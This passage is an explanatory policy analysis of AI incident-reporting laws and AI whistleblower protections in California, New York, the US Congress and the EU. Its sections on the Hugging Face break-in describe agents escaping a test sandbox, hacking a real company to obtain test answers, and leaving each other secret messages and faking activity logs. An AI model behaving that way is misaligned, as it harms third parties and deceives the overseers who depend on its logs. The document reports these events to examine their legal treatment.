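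The public will see very little of this, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Lawmakers feared that publishing them could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. From 2027 the office must issue a yearly overview without company names. SB 53's exemption departs from the California Report's general preference for publication, though the report allowed for cases in which only an agency should receive the information.

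Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which may not exceed $1 million per violation. The law also protects some employees who report dangers.

### New York, training data and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses SB 53's thresholds and definition of a critical safety incident, but gives companies 72 hours to report one. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), the 72 hours begin when a company determines that an incident has happened or learns facts that make it reasonable to think so. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York also exempts the reports from its public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

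Another California law, AB 2013, is closer to what the ethics camp asked for in 2023. It requires companies of any revenue that offer generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) to publish a summary of the data used to train it. DAIR also asked for disclosure of model architectures, which neither California law requires.

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models on the EU market, whatever the maker's revenue. Bommasani and colleagues note that makers must publish a summary of their training data and give further information to regulators and to the firms that build on their models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Makers of such models must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. One death or serious harm to one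 person's health can count as a serious incident, so the EU rule covers far more incidents than the American ones.

Companies can show that they comply with the EU rules by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Three of these are close to risks on SB 53's list, so the risks companies must assess under the EU rules also lean towards the safety camp's concerns, even though the EU definition of an incident is broad.

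The United States has no general federal disclosure duty for AI companies. CNA explained in September 2026 that other federal laws cover some AI incidents. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of finding that it matters to investors, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misleads people about its safeguards. But a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell anyone.

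### The break-in at Hugging Face

Case C, a real incident, tested these rules in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and put the agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the sandbox had one opening, a service that fetched software packages. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find the answers to the test.

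The attack began on 11 July, according to Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, then announced it on 16 July. On 21 July, OpenAI said its agents were responsible.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that OpenAI may not have had to report any of this. Nobody was hurt and the damage was limited, which rules out the three kinds of incident that require harm. That leaves deception, where every part of the definition has to be met:

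- The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear from public accounts whether they had tried to hide it or had simply used every available means to finish the task.
- OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests arguably doesn't apply. KQED's summary, that the law excludes such evaluations, is too broad.
- The incident must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest part to prove, because a break-in with little damage is a long way from mass casualties.

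At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services agreed that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Evidence about the first point became stronger later that month, when outside investigators found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. RAISE would not have helped even if it had been in force, because it uses the same definition.

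The quarterly summaries offer another route, because a large developer's framework must address the risk that a model circumvents oversight during internal use. But the company only has to summarise assessments it has made, and the law sets no minimum for them. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a duty can encourage companies to assess less. Any summary would also have been confidential.

So most of what the public knows came from voluntary disclosure. OpenAI described the attack, told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement, and gave the research groups METR and Redwood Research access to investigate. Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded.

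This record is weak evidence that companies will volunteer such information. Hugging Face had already made the attack public when OpenAI came forward. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

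Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, or expose a security failure, whether or not anyone has been harmed. They argue that regulators need a report to find out whether an incident was deceptive or dangerous, so the law shouldn't require companies to establish this first.

### The three cases under these laws

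The table assumes that the companies in cases B and C exceed the thresholds and operate in all of these places.

| Law | A: hiring model | B: chatbot | C: break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE | Excluded: the model is too small, and discrimination is not a catastrophic risk | Framework and transparency report required; the injury is probably not reportable | Arguably not reportable |
| AB 2013 | Excluded unless the system is generative | Summary of training data; nothing about the injury | Nothing before release |
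| EU rules for general-purpose models | Excluded: not a general-purpose model | Serious injury reportable to the AI Office | Unclear while the model is unreleased |

Case B is uncertain under the state laws because they don't define "loss of control". A lawyer could argue that a chatbot that encourages self-harm against its maker's wishes is out of control and has caused bodily injury. But the phrase appears among provisions about weapons, cyberattacks and stolen models, so a company would have good grounds to read it more narrowly.

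### Do other laws fill the gap?

AI ethics advocates can fairly complain that the frontier AI laws mostly address catastrophic risks. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he similarly warned that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". The law he signed a year later also covers only the largest models.

Supporters of these laws can reply that other laws already cover discrimination and consumer harm, and that frontier rules don't weaken those laws. SB 53 supports the second point because its duties add to those under other laws, so a company can't use a filed report to escape them. New York's attorney general has also assigned a single new unit to enforce RAISE alongside chatbot and data security laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

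The reply works fairly well for case B. New York requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts, although a general-purpose chatbot may not count as a companion. Another law, against chatbots that encourage suicide, takes effect in June 2027, but The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes it as focused on minors, and the man in case B is an adult. He can still sue and show the court his conversation with the chatbot.

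The reply is much weaker for case A. Discrimination in hiring is illegal, but outside a few places such as New York City, the laws against it don't require firms to publish anything that would reveal it. Rejected applicants can't see the pattern of discrimination, just as outsiders can't see secret laboratory tests. Supporters might say those tests need a special reporting duty because they are hidden, while victims of ordinary harm can speak for themselves, but that reasoning gives the applicants as strong a claim to disclosure as the safety camp has. The evidence that models discriminate is also more established than the evidence that they escape control.

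The main federal proposal would leave that gap open. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, note that the new version would expand the reporting of safety incidents. That could cover another case like Hugging Face, but a small firm that sells hiring software would still not have to report anything.

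## How did whistleblower protection become a demand of both camps?

When a company leaves something out of its own safety report, its employees may be the only people who know, and they can lose their jobs or savings for telling anyone. AI ethics researchers faced this problem at Google in 2020. Safety researchers took it up as a cause in 2024, after the public learned that OpenAI made departing staff promise never to criticise it.

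### Google, Pinterest and Facebook

Shortly before she lost her job at Google in December 2020, Timnit Gebru asked on Twitter whether anyone was working on rules to protect ethical AI researchers, similar to whistleblower protection. She was already in a dispute with her managers over "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper the pause letter later cited. They had told her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and how, and wrote that if Google wouldn't tell her, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored recent work on reducing the harms it described.

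The paper Gebru co-wrote warned that large language models use a lot of energy and can reproduce the prejudices in the text they learn from. No law forbade either, so a statute that protected only reports of lawbreaking would not have helped her.

In February 2021 Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, who led the ethical-AI team with Gebru, and said she had moved confidential documents out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. A month later Google Walkout for Real Change, a group that grew out of a 2018 staff protest over sexual harassment, urged lawmakers to strengthen whistleblower protection for AI researchers.

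Ifeoma Ozoma came to the issue through Pinterest's treatment of its staff. She had worked there on public policy, and in 2020 she and a colleague, Aerica Shimizu Banks, publicly accused the company of race and sex discrimination. Pinterest at first said it had treated both women fairly. Ozoma had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and a 2018 California law overrode such agreements for sexual harassment and sex discrimination but not for race discrimination. She helped write and promote a broader law, the Silenced No More Act, which California's governor signed in October 2021. Since 2022, it has barred employers from using settlements of legal complaints to hide harassment or discrimination of any kind. Exit agreements that limit what employees may say about their workplace must also state that employees can still discuss unlawful acts there.

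Frances Haugen testified to the US Senate in the same week. She had been a product manager on a Facebook team that dealt with election interference and misinformation, and she had copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before she left. In one of them, Facebook's researchers wrote that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure applied only to girls who already had such issues. Haugen also argued that Facebook's ranking algorithm favoured angry posts because they kept people engaged.

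Ranking posts in this way was also legal, so Haugen's lawyers filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, arguing that Facebook's statements to investors contradicted its own research. Misleading investors is illegal, and Congress had strengthened protection for people who report it, both after the Enron fraud and after the 2008 financial crisis. Haugen could use those laws because Facebook was publicly traded. Privately held companies, such as OpenAI in 2024, make few of the public statements to investors that such a complaint depends on.

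### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in the spring of 2024. Quartz quoted him as saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement that also forbade them to mention that it existed. If they refused, the company could cancel equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused with nearly $2 million at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

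The journalist Kelsey Piper reported the agreements in Vox in May 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to people's equity, and that the company had never carried it out. Piper then published company documents containing the clause and his signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. Some accounts, including Quartz's, say that Kokotajlo gave up his equity. He expected to lose it when he refused to sign, but OpenAI later let him keep it.

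His complaint about OpenAI resembled Gebru's about Google. He told Fortune (2024) that people who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence faced a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish.

Other companies had similar clauses. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some former employees had signed non-disparagement agreements and said it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

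### The Right to Warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

- A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, and will not punish such criticism by taking away money people have already earned.
- It will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
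- It will let them raise concerns with any of these, or with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

The signatories conceded in the fourth principle that once an adequate anonymous channel exists, employees should try it first. Until then, they argued, employees should be free to go to the public.

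The risks they listed match the three test cases surprisingly well. The first, the entrenchment of existing inequalities, covers the hiring model in case A. The second, manipulation and misinformation, best fits case B, the chatbot that encourages self-harm. The third, the loss of control of autonomous systems, possibly ending in human extinction, is the fear that case C raises. An employee could use the four principles to warn about any of these risks.

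But the letter's signatories came from the safety camp. According to Time, eleven of the thirteen were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, well-known computer scientists who warn of catastrophe, endorsed the letter. Six signatories stayed anonymous, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The only current employee who gave his name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

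No ethics organisation is among the endorsers, and the signatories mentioned earlier whistleblowers only in passing, writing that others had spoken about these issues before them. But Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who represented the group for free, had also advised Haugen.

The ethics camp had less to object to than in 2023, because people could support a right to warn without believing that AI might cause human extinction. Scepticism came from elsewhere. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the group called the companies reckless but offered few details. The criticism was fair, although the group could not easily provide those details while it was still asking for permission to disclose them.

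OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous hotline, and in October 2024 it published its whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute graded seven leading AI companies in July 2025 and found that OpenAI was still the only one to have published its policy in full. The hotline, the published policy and the release from the old agreements together met most of the first principle and part of the second. OpenAI did not promise not to retaliate against people who took confidential information to the public.

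### Dangers that are legal

The signatories said they asked companies to make these promises because ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the dangers that worried the signatories were not illegal.

An engineer at the firm in case A is in the best position, because rejecting applicants for their ethnicity is illegal, and ordinary whistleblower laws were written for reports of illegal conduct. In case B, an employee might notice, before anyone is hurt, that the chatbot sometimes encourages self-harm. The company may lose a lawsuit one day, but she would struggle to name a law it has already broken.

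Employees are most exposed in Case C. Sayidali and colleagues imagine someone at OpenAI who foresaw the break-in at Hugging Face and warned the government. They think it is unclear whether any law would have protected her, because nothing illegal had happened yet. A pending federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger even if no law had been broken.

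The gap is widest for the safety camp, because few laws deal with the events it fears and most of those events haven't happened. But it also affects the ethics camp, since Gebru's paper and most of what Haugen revealed concerned harm from products that were legal to sell.

### Dismissals in 2026

In early January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president whose team wrote the rules for how people may use its products. She had told colleagues she opposed an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT hold sexually explicit conversations. She also thought the company's safeguards against child exploitation were too weak and that it could not reliably keep teenagers away from adult content, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*.

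OpenAI told her that it was firing her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The company said that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* noted that an advisory council on well-being had also asked OpenAI to reconsider the launch. The council's request makes her objection look reasonable but doesn't show why she lost her job. Sayidali and colleagues argue that hardly anyone could prove that such a dismissal was retaliation, and that her former colleagues will draw their own conclusions.

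A second dispute followed on 1 October, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the research group that investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, he said OpenAI had fired him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni, who had worked on an agreement between companies to keep AI models' reasoning readable to people, said he had removed sensitive details from what he shared.

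In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that nobody at the company would know what was allowed if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now end a career. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI has not said publicly what the breach was, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

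Two days before the firings, OpenAI had signed a voluntary White House accord in which AI companies agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), presented the dismissals as proof that voluntary promises fail. That argument assumes the three told the whole story. The dispute does expose a weakness in the Right to Warn principles, which let employees approach independent organisations as long as they protect trade secrets. If the company alone decides what counts as a secret, it can treat almost any conversation with an evaluator as a violation. Google had also cited confidential documents when it fired Mitchell five years earlier.

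### What a resignation can do

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. His announcement on X drew more than 125 million views. He wrote that senior people at the AI companies softened their language in the press but told colleagues privately that they were afraid. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on aligning its models with human aims, publicly agreed with him. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reported that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

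Within days, members of Congress from both parties called for new rules, including some who rarely speak about AI, and one Republican asked for a special session. The reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from employees of AI companies, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. Congress was reacting to the attack on Hugging Face as well as to Coxon, and that week Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI to demand details of the attack.

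Coxon gave officials very little to investigate, however. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but worried about what pressure would make it do later. A regulator can't investigate that worry, or private remarks by people he didn't name. A whistleblower can include test results and internal messages in a protected report, and an agency with legal powers can demand further evidence. The whistleblower can also stay in the job, perhaps without colleagues learning of the report, and report again if nothing improves, while someone who resigns loses access to later evidence.

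But a protected report may have no effect. Andreas Kirsch, a scientist at Google DeepMind in Britain, had signed a contract that forbade him to criticise Google for the rest of his life. He says he complained about the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September 2026 and nothing changed. He then quit over Google's military work and posted the clause on X on 21 October. The same day, Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had resigned over Google's work for the American and Israeli militaries, told the BBC about the same restriction. Nine days later a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left, and Google soon dropped the lifetime ban from new contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, but left existing contracts unchanged.

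British law already voids any clause that prevents a protected disclosure, but only some criticism qualifies. An employee who doubted that Google could enforce the ban thought it would still scare people into silence. The staff who objected to it had different worries. Kirsch and Liguori left over military contracts, a central concern of the ethics camp, while some of those who stayed feared that the ban would stop them from warning the public about the risks of AI.

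Haugen had combined the two methods by giving documents to regulators and lawmakers who could act on them, and to journalists who could make them hard to ignore.

Public protest works best for people whom companies are afraid to lose. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that AI companies respond to criticism from staff partly because they worry about hiring and keeping talent. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* applies the same reasoning to people who would rather stay. American labour law protects even two employees who act together over their working conditions, though a dozen leading researchers who threatened to walk out would hardly need that protection. The low-paid workers who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT have no such leverage. If one resigned in protest, the company could replace her within days, and few people would hear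 what she had seen.

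## What protection does an AI whistleblower have today?

The United States has no federal whistleblower law for AI companies. An employee who reports a danger has to rely on state law, or on older federal laws that cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as misleading investors. Her protection therefore depends on where she works, what her job is and whether the danger is already illegal. California gave some employees of frontier developers extra rights in 2025. A broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, had not become law by early December 2026.

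### What a whistleblower law has to settle

Suppose an engineer reports a fault in her company's product and loses her job. Her chances of getting it back depend on choices that lawmakers made when they wrote the law. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for drafters, cover most of them:

- **People.** A law may protect only employees, or also contractors and former staff.
- **Subject.** Some laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, while others include dangers that break no law.
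- **Belief.** Most laws require a reasonable belief, so a whistleblower who turns out to be wrong keeps her protection if she had good grounds.
- **Recipient.** Managers and regulators usually count. Journalists usually don't.
- **Remedies.** A court may order the company to rehire her, repay her wages or compensate her for other losses.
- **Waivers.** Unless the law forbids it, a company can have staff sign these rights away, or agree to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a jury.

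Ganz and Koch would also require companies to tell employees about their rights, and they set out duties for the agencies that receive reports.

Each choice trades off useful disclosures against a company's legitimate interest in its trade secrets, as OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* points out. Many laws deal with this by letting employees take confidential documents to a regulator but not to a newspaper.

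### California's special rights for safety staff

SB 53 gives special rights to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They can report to the state's attorney general, to a federal authority, or to someone inside the company with the power to act. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

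Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Luskin (2025) criticizes the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but counts this channel, the protection of internal reports and the duty to post notices of employees' rights in the workplace as steps forward.

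Everyone else at a frontier developer relies on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, a general whistleblower law for all industries. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this law protects only reports of legal violations and covers employees but not contractors, whom frontier companies often use for red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its flaws).

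Because SB 53 is a law, section 1102.5 should protect a product engineer with no safety duties who reports that her company has ignored its own published safety framework. It won't protect her if she reports a dangerous practice that the framework allows and no other law forbids.

### How the California law became narrower

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, corporate officer or board member. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), a San Francisco Public Press investigation, found that amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 restricted who could report and what they could report. One amendment excluded catastrophic harm caused by "lawful activity of the federal government". Two months earlier, the Defense Department had announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. An employee who feared that a military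 system would kill people by accident might therefore have no special protection.

Nobody has said publicly who asked for the changes. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, told the Public Press that he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. A legislative committee released letters from companies and advocacy groups but withheld direct correspondence with Wiener, which the law allowed it to withhold but did not require it to.

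Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower protections. Its vice president, Sunny Gandhi, said that if too many people were covered, more of them would use the protections unfairly against the companies, which wanted to protect their trade secrets and avoid public disputes. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy, a local transparency group, had backed an early draft and regretted the narrowing. Gandhi's concern about secrets is reasonable, but the law already limits who can receive a report. Sending documents to the attorney general doesn't give them to a competitor, so the restriction on job titles adds little protection for secrets.

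Wiener also described SB 53 as the first law he knew of to protect people who report unsafe practices that may be legal, but Winshell found older ones. Federal laws on aviation, cars and railways protect employees and contractors who report safety hazards, even if no one has broken a law, and California's health care law protects staff and patients who report unsafe conditions.

SB 53 covers a danger that has yet to cause harm, provided that it results from a catastrophic risk, though the investigation's comparison table wrongly marks the law as offering no protection before harm occurs. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a flaw would cause. The law requires reasonable cause rather than proof, but the whistleblower still has to decide whether a flaw could kill dozens of people or only a few. If a court later finds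 that she had no good reason to expect a catastrophe, she loses her case.

### What the federal bill would protect

Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Chuck Grassley of Iowa, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the controversy over OpenAI's exit agreements helped persuade lawmakers that existing law had gaps. The office of Senator Coons (2025), who leads the Democratic sponsors, gave the broader reason that technology companies know far more about the risks of their products than regulators, independent researchers and the public do.

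The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers reports about two things, one of which is an "AI security vulnerability". This is a failure or lapse in security that could let someone, including a foreign government, acquire state-of-the-art AI by theft or other means. A weakness that could let a spy copy a frontier model's weights would qualify. The term doesn't cover attacks by an AI system.

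The bill defines an "AI violation" as either a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum for a model's size or a company's revenue. Its definition of AI is very broad but excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor. A company might use that exception to argue that a chatbot inside its office software isn't covered.

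The bill takes the phrase "substantial and specific danger" from the law that has protected federal employees for decades. "Substantial" refers to how serious and likely the harm is, and "specific" means that the whistleblower can point to a definite danger instead of a general worry. Jacob Coxon's fear that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade would probably be too general. A test log showing that a model disables its monitoring, in a product the company plans to release next week, would be much more likely to qualify. According to Sayidali and colleagues, courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up.

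SB 53 uses almost the same words, but the danger must also result from a catastrophic risk. Suppose a safety tester finds that a medical chatbot recommends a fatal combination of drugs, and she expects about 20 deaths if nobody fixes it. This is a substantial and specific danger to public health, but it falls short of SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so its danger clause wouldn't protect her.

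Under the federal bill's wording, the violation is the company's failure to respond to the danger. If an employee goes to a regulator before her managers know about the problem, the company could argue that it hasn't failed to respond yet. She would be safer telling her managers first, which the bill also protects.

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover current and former employees and contractors. They could report to a regulator, law enforcement, a member of Congress or someone with authority inside the company. If they faced retaliation, they would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department reached no final decision within 180 days, they could take the case to a jury in federal court. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* argues that this option protects them from the long delays common in administrative cases.

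The bill takes its procedure from a federal aviation law. A fired employee has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal, and the company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. This burden of proof would matter in disputes such as the one over Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal from OpenAI, if her objections counted as protected reports. The aviation law allows only 90 days to file a complaint, so an employee may have to act quickly even though the bill allows years to bring the court case.

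Under the bill, an employee who wins would get her job back, double her lost wages with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes that the bill offers no reward for a report, unlike the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for securities fraud.

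### New York's broader state law

New York already has a general law that comes close to the federal bill. It protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", and unlike California's general law, it also covers contractors. Workers usually have to give the employer a chance to fix the problem before going to a public body, with exceptions such as imminent danger. The state's RAISE Act relies on this law instead of adopting narrower rules like SB 53's.

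In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked people who knew of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through a secure portal. She cited cybersecurity, economic and broader safety risks. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, she can act on tips under the state's data security law, the federal law against computer hacking and her general powers over illegal conduct, and from January 2027 also under RAISE.

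Her appeal gives insiders an official who wants to hear from them, but no new protection from being fired. For that they still need the employment law, which mostly helps people who work in New York, while many of the largest AI companies are based in California.

### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, including product safety, consumer protection, data protection and network security. The AI Act extended this protection to people who report breaches of its own rules from August 2026. The directive covers a wider group than any of the American laws, including volunteers, job applicants and the staff of suppliers. It is the only one of these laws that protects some disclosures to the public, for example when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent.

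The directive protects reports of breaches of the law, so a report of danger alone isn't covered. But the AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce the risks, so ignoring a danger is often a breach. An employee who believes that her company has done this can report an infringement. In the United States, she would often have nothing illegal to report.

All these laws accept a reasonable belief. They differ much more on the other points:

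| | SB 53 (special rights) | Federal bill (not yet law) | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Employees who deal with critical safety risks | Current and former employees and contractors | Anyone with a work-related connection, paid or unpaid |
| Subject | Dangers from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of federal law; unanswered substantial and specific dangers; security lapses that expose advanced AI to theft | Breaches of EU law in listed fields and of the AI Act |
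| Recipient | State attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority in the company | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, people with authority in the company | Internal channels and authorities; the public in some cases |
| Remedies | Protection of pay and benefits, court orders, legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees | Interim relief and compensation under national law |
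| Waivers | Contracts can't block protected reports | Contracts can't waive rights or force arbitration first | Contracts can't waive rights or force arbitration first |

The directive is weak in practice outside Europe, because member states put it into effect through their own laws, which mainly help people who work in Europe. An engineer in San Francisco would have difficulty using it against her employer, even if the company sells its model in Paris.

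### Three employees, three reports

SB 53 doesn't protect an engineer who reports the hiring model in case A, because her firm doesn't train frontier models. But discrimination in hiring is illegal, so if she works in California, section 1102.5 protects her report to a manager or a government agency, unless she is a contractor. New York's law would cover her as an employee or a contractor, and so would the federal bill, because discrimination in hiring breaks federal law. EU protection is weak for now, because discrimination is not among the directive's listed fields and the AI Act's main duties for hiring systems have yet to take effect. To be protected there, she would probably need to find a breach of data protection rules.

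In case B, a reviewer warns her managers about the chatbot and they do nothing. One man's injury isn't a catastrophe under SB 53. California's general law probably won't help her either, unless the chatbot falls under rules on AI companions. In New York, she could report a substantial and specific danger to public health. The federal bill would protect her for the same reason, and Legal 500 cites chatbots that reinforce users' delusions as an example of why the bill is needed. In the EU, failure to report a serious injury could breach the AI Act, and she could then report that breach.

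Case C is difficult because protection depends largely on timing and job title. Before the model breaks into an outside system, a safety tester in California could use SB 53 if she had good reason to think that the model's abilities might lead to mass casualties or enormous damage, but a colleague in sales with the same test results couldn't. After the break-in, either of them might have reasonable cause to believe that someone had broken hacking laws, so section 1102.5 would apply, although it's unsettled whether a company commits that crime when its model acts against instructions. New York's law and the federal bill would protect a warning before or after the break-in if the danger was specific and, under the federal bill, the company hadn't dealt with it. Protection under the EU rules is again uncertain while the model is unreleased, but a report about network security may fall within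 the directive.

None of the American laws would clearly protect the employee in case C if she first warned the company whose computers the model was about to enter, or an outside evaluator such as METR, because neither is a regulator or her employer. Warning the intended victim may prevent more harm than reporting to the attorney general, but it carries more legal risk.

### Does the protection serve both camps?

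Disclosure laws barely cover case A, but of the three cases it has the best whistleblower protection in the United States. Ethics advocates therefore have less to complain about on whistleblower protection than on safety reports. The special rights in SB 53 serve safety advocates, and only those in certain jobs. Other employees in California have no protection if they want to report a danger that breaks no law, whether a harmful chatbot or a model that might escape control.

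The federal bill would help both camps. Its standard doesn't rank catastrophe above injury to one group of users, and it applies to small firms as well as to OpenAI. It still suits the safety camp slightly better, because its list of dangers includes safety, health and national security, while unfairness, loss of privacy and exploitation count only if they break federal law or threaten something on the list. Timnit Gebru would have struggled to present her paper's warnings about energy use and prejudice as a specific danger to public health. She also wanted to publish her findings, and the bill protects only reports to officials and within the company.

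Frances Haugen would have come closer to qualifying for protection, because Facebook's research on teenage girls concerned public health, but the bill wouldn't have protected her disclosures to journalists.

### The gaps its supporters want to close

Some of the bill's strongest supporters want to amend it. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a policy analysis named after the bill, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) conclude that the bill already meets most of the requirements for a strong law, but they propose five categories of changes. One would address reports about breaches of state AI laws, which the current text omits. An employee who told a federal agency that her company had broken SB 53 would have to rely on California law, or show that the breach also violated federal law or left a serious danger unaddressed.

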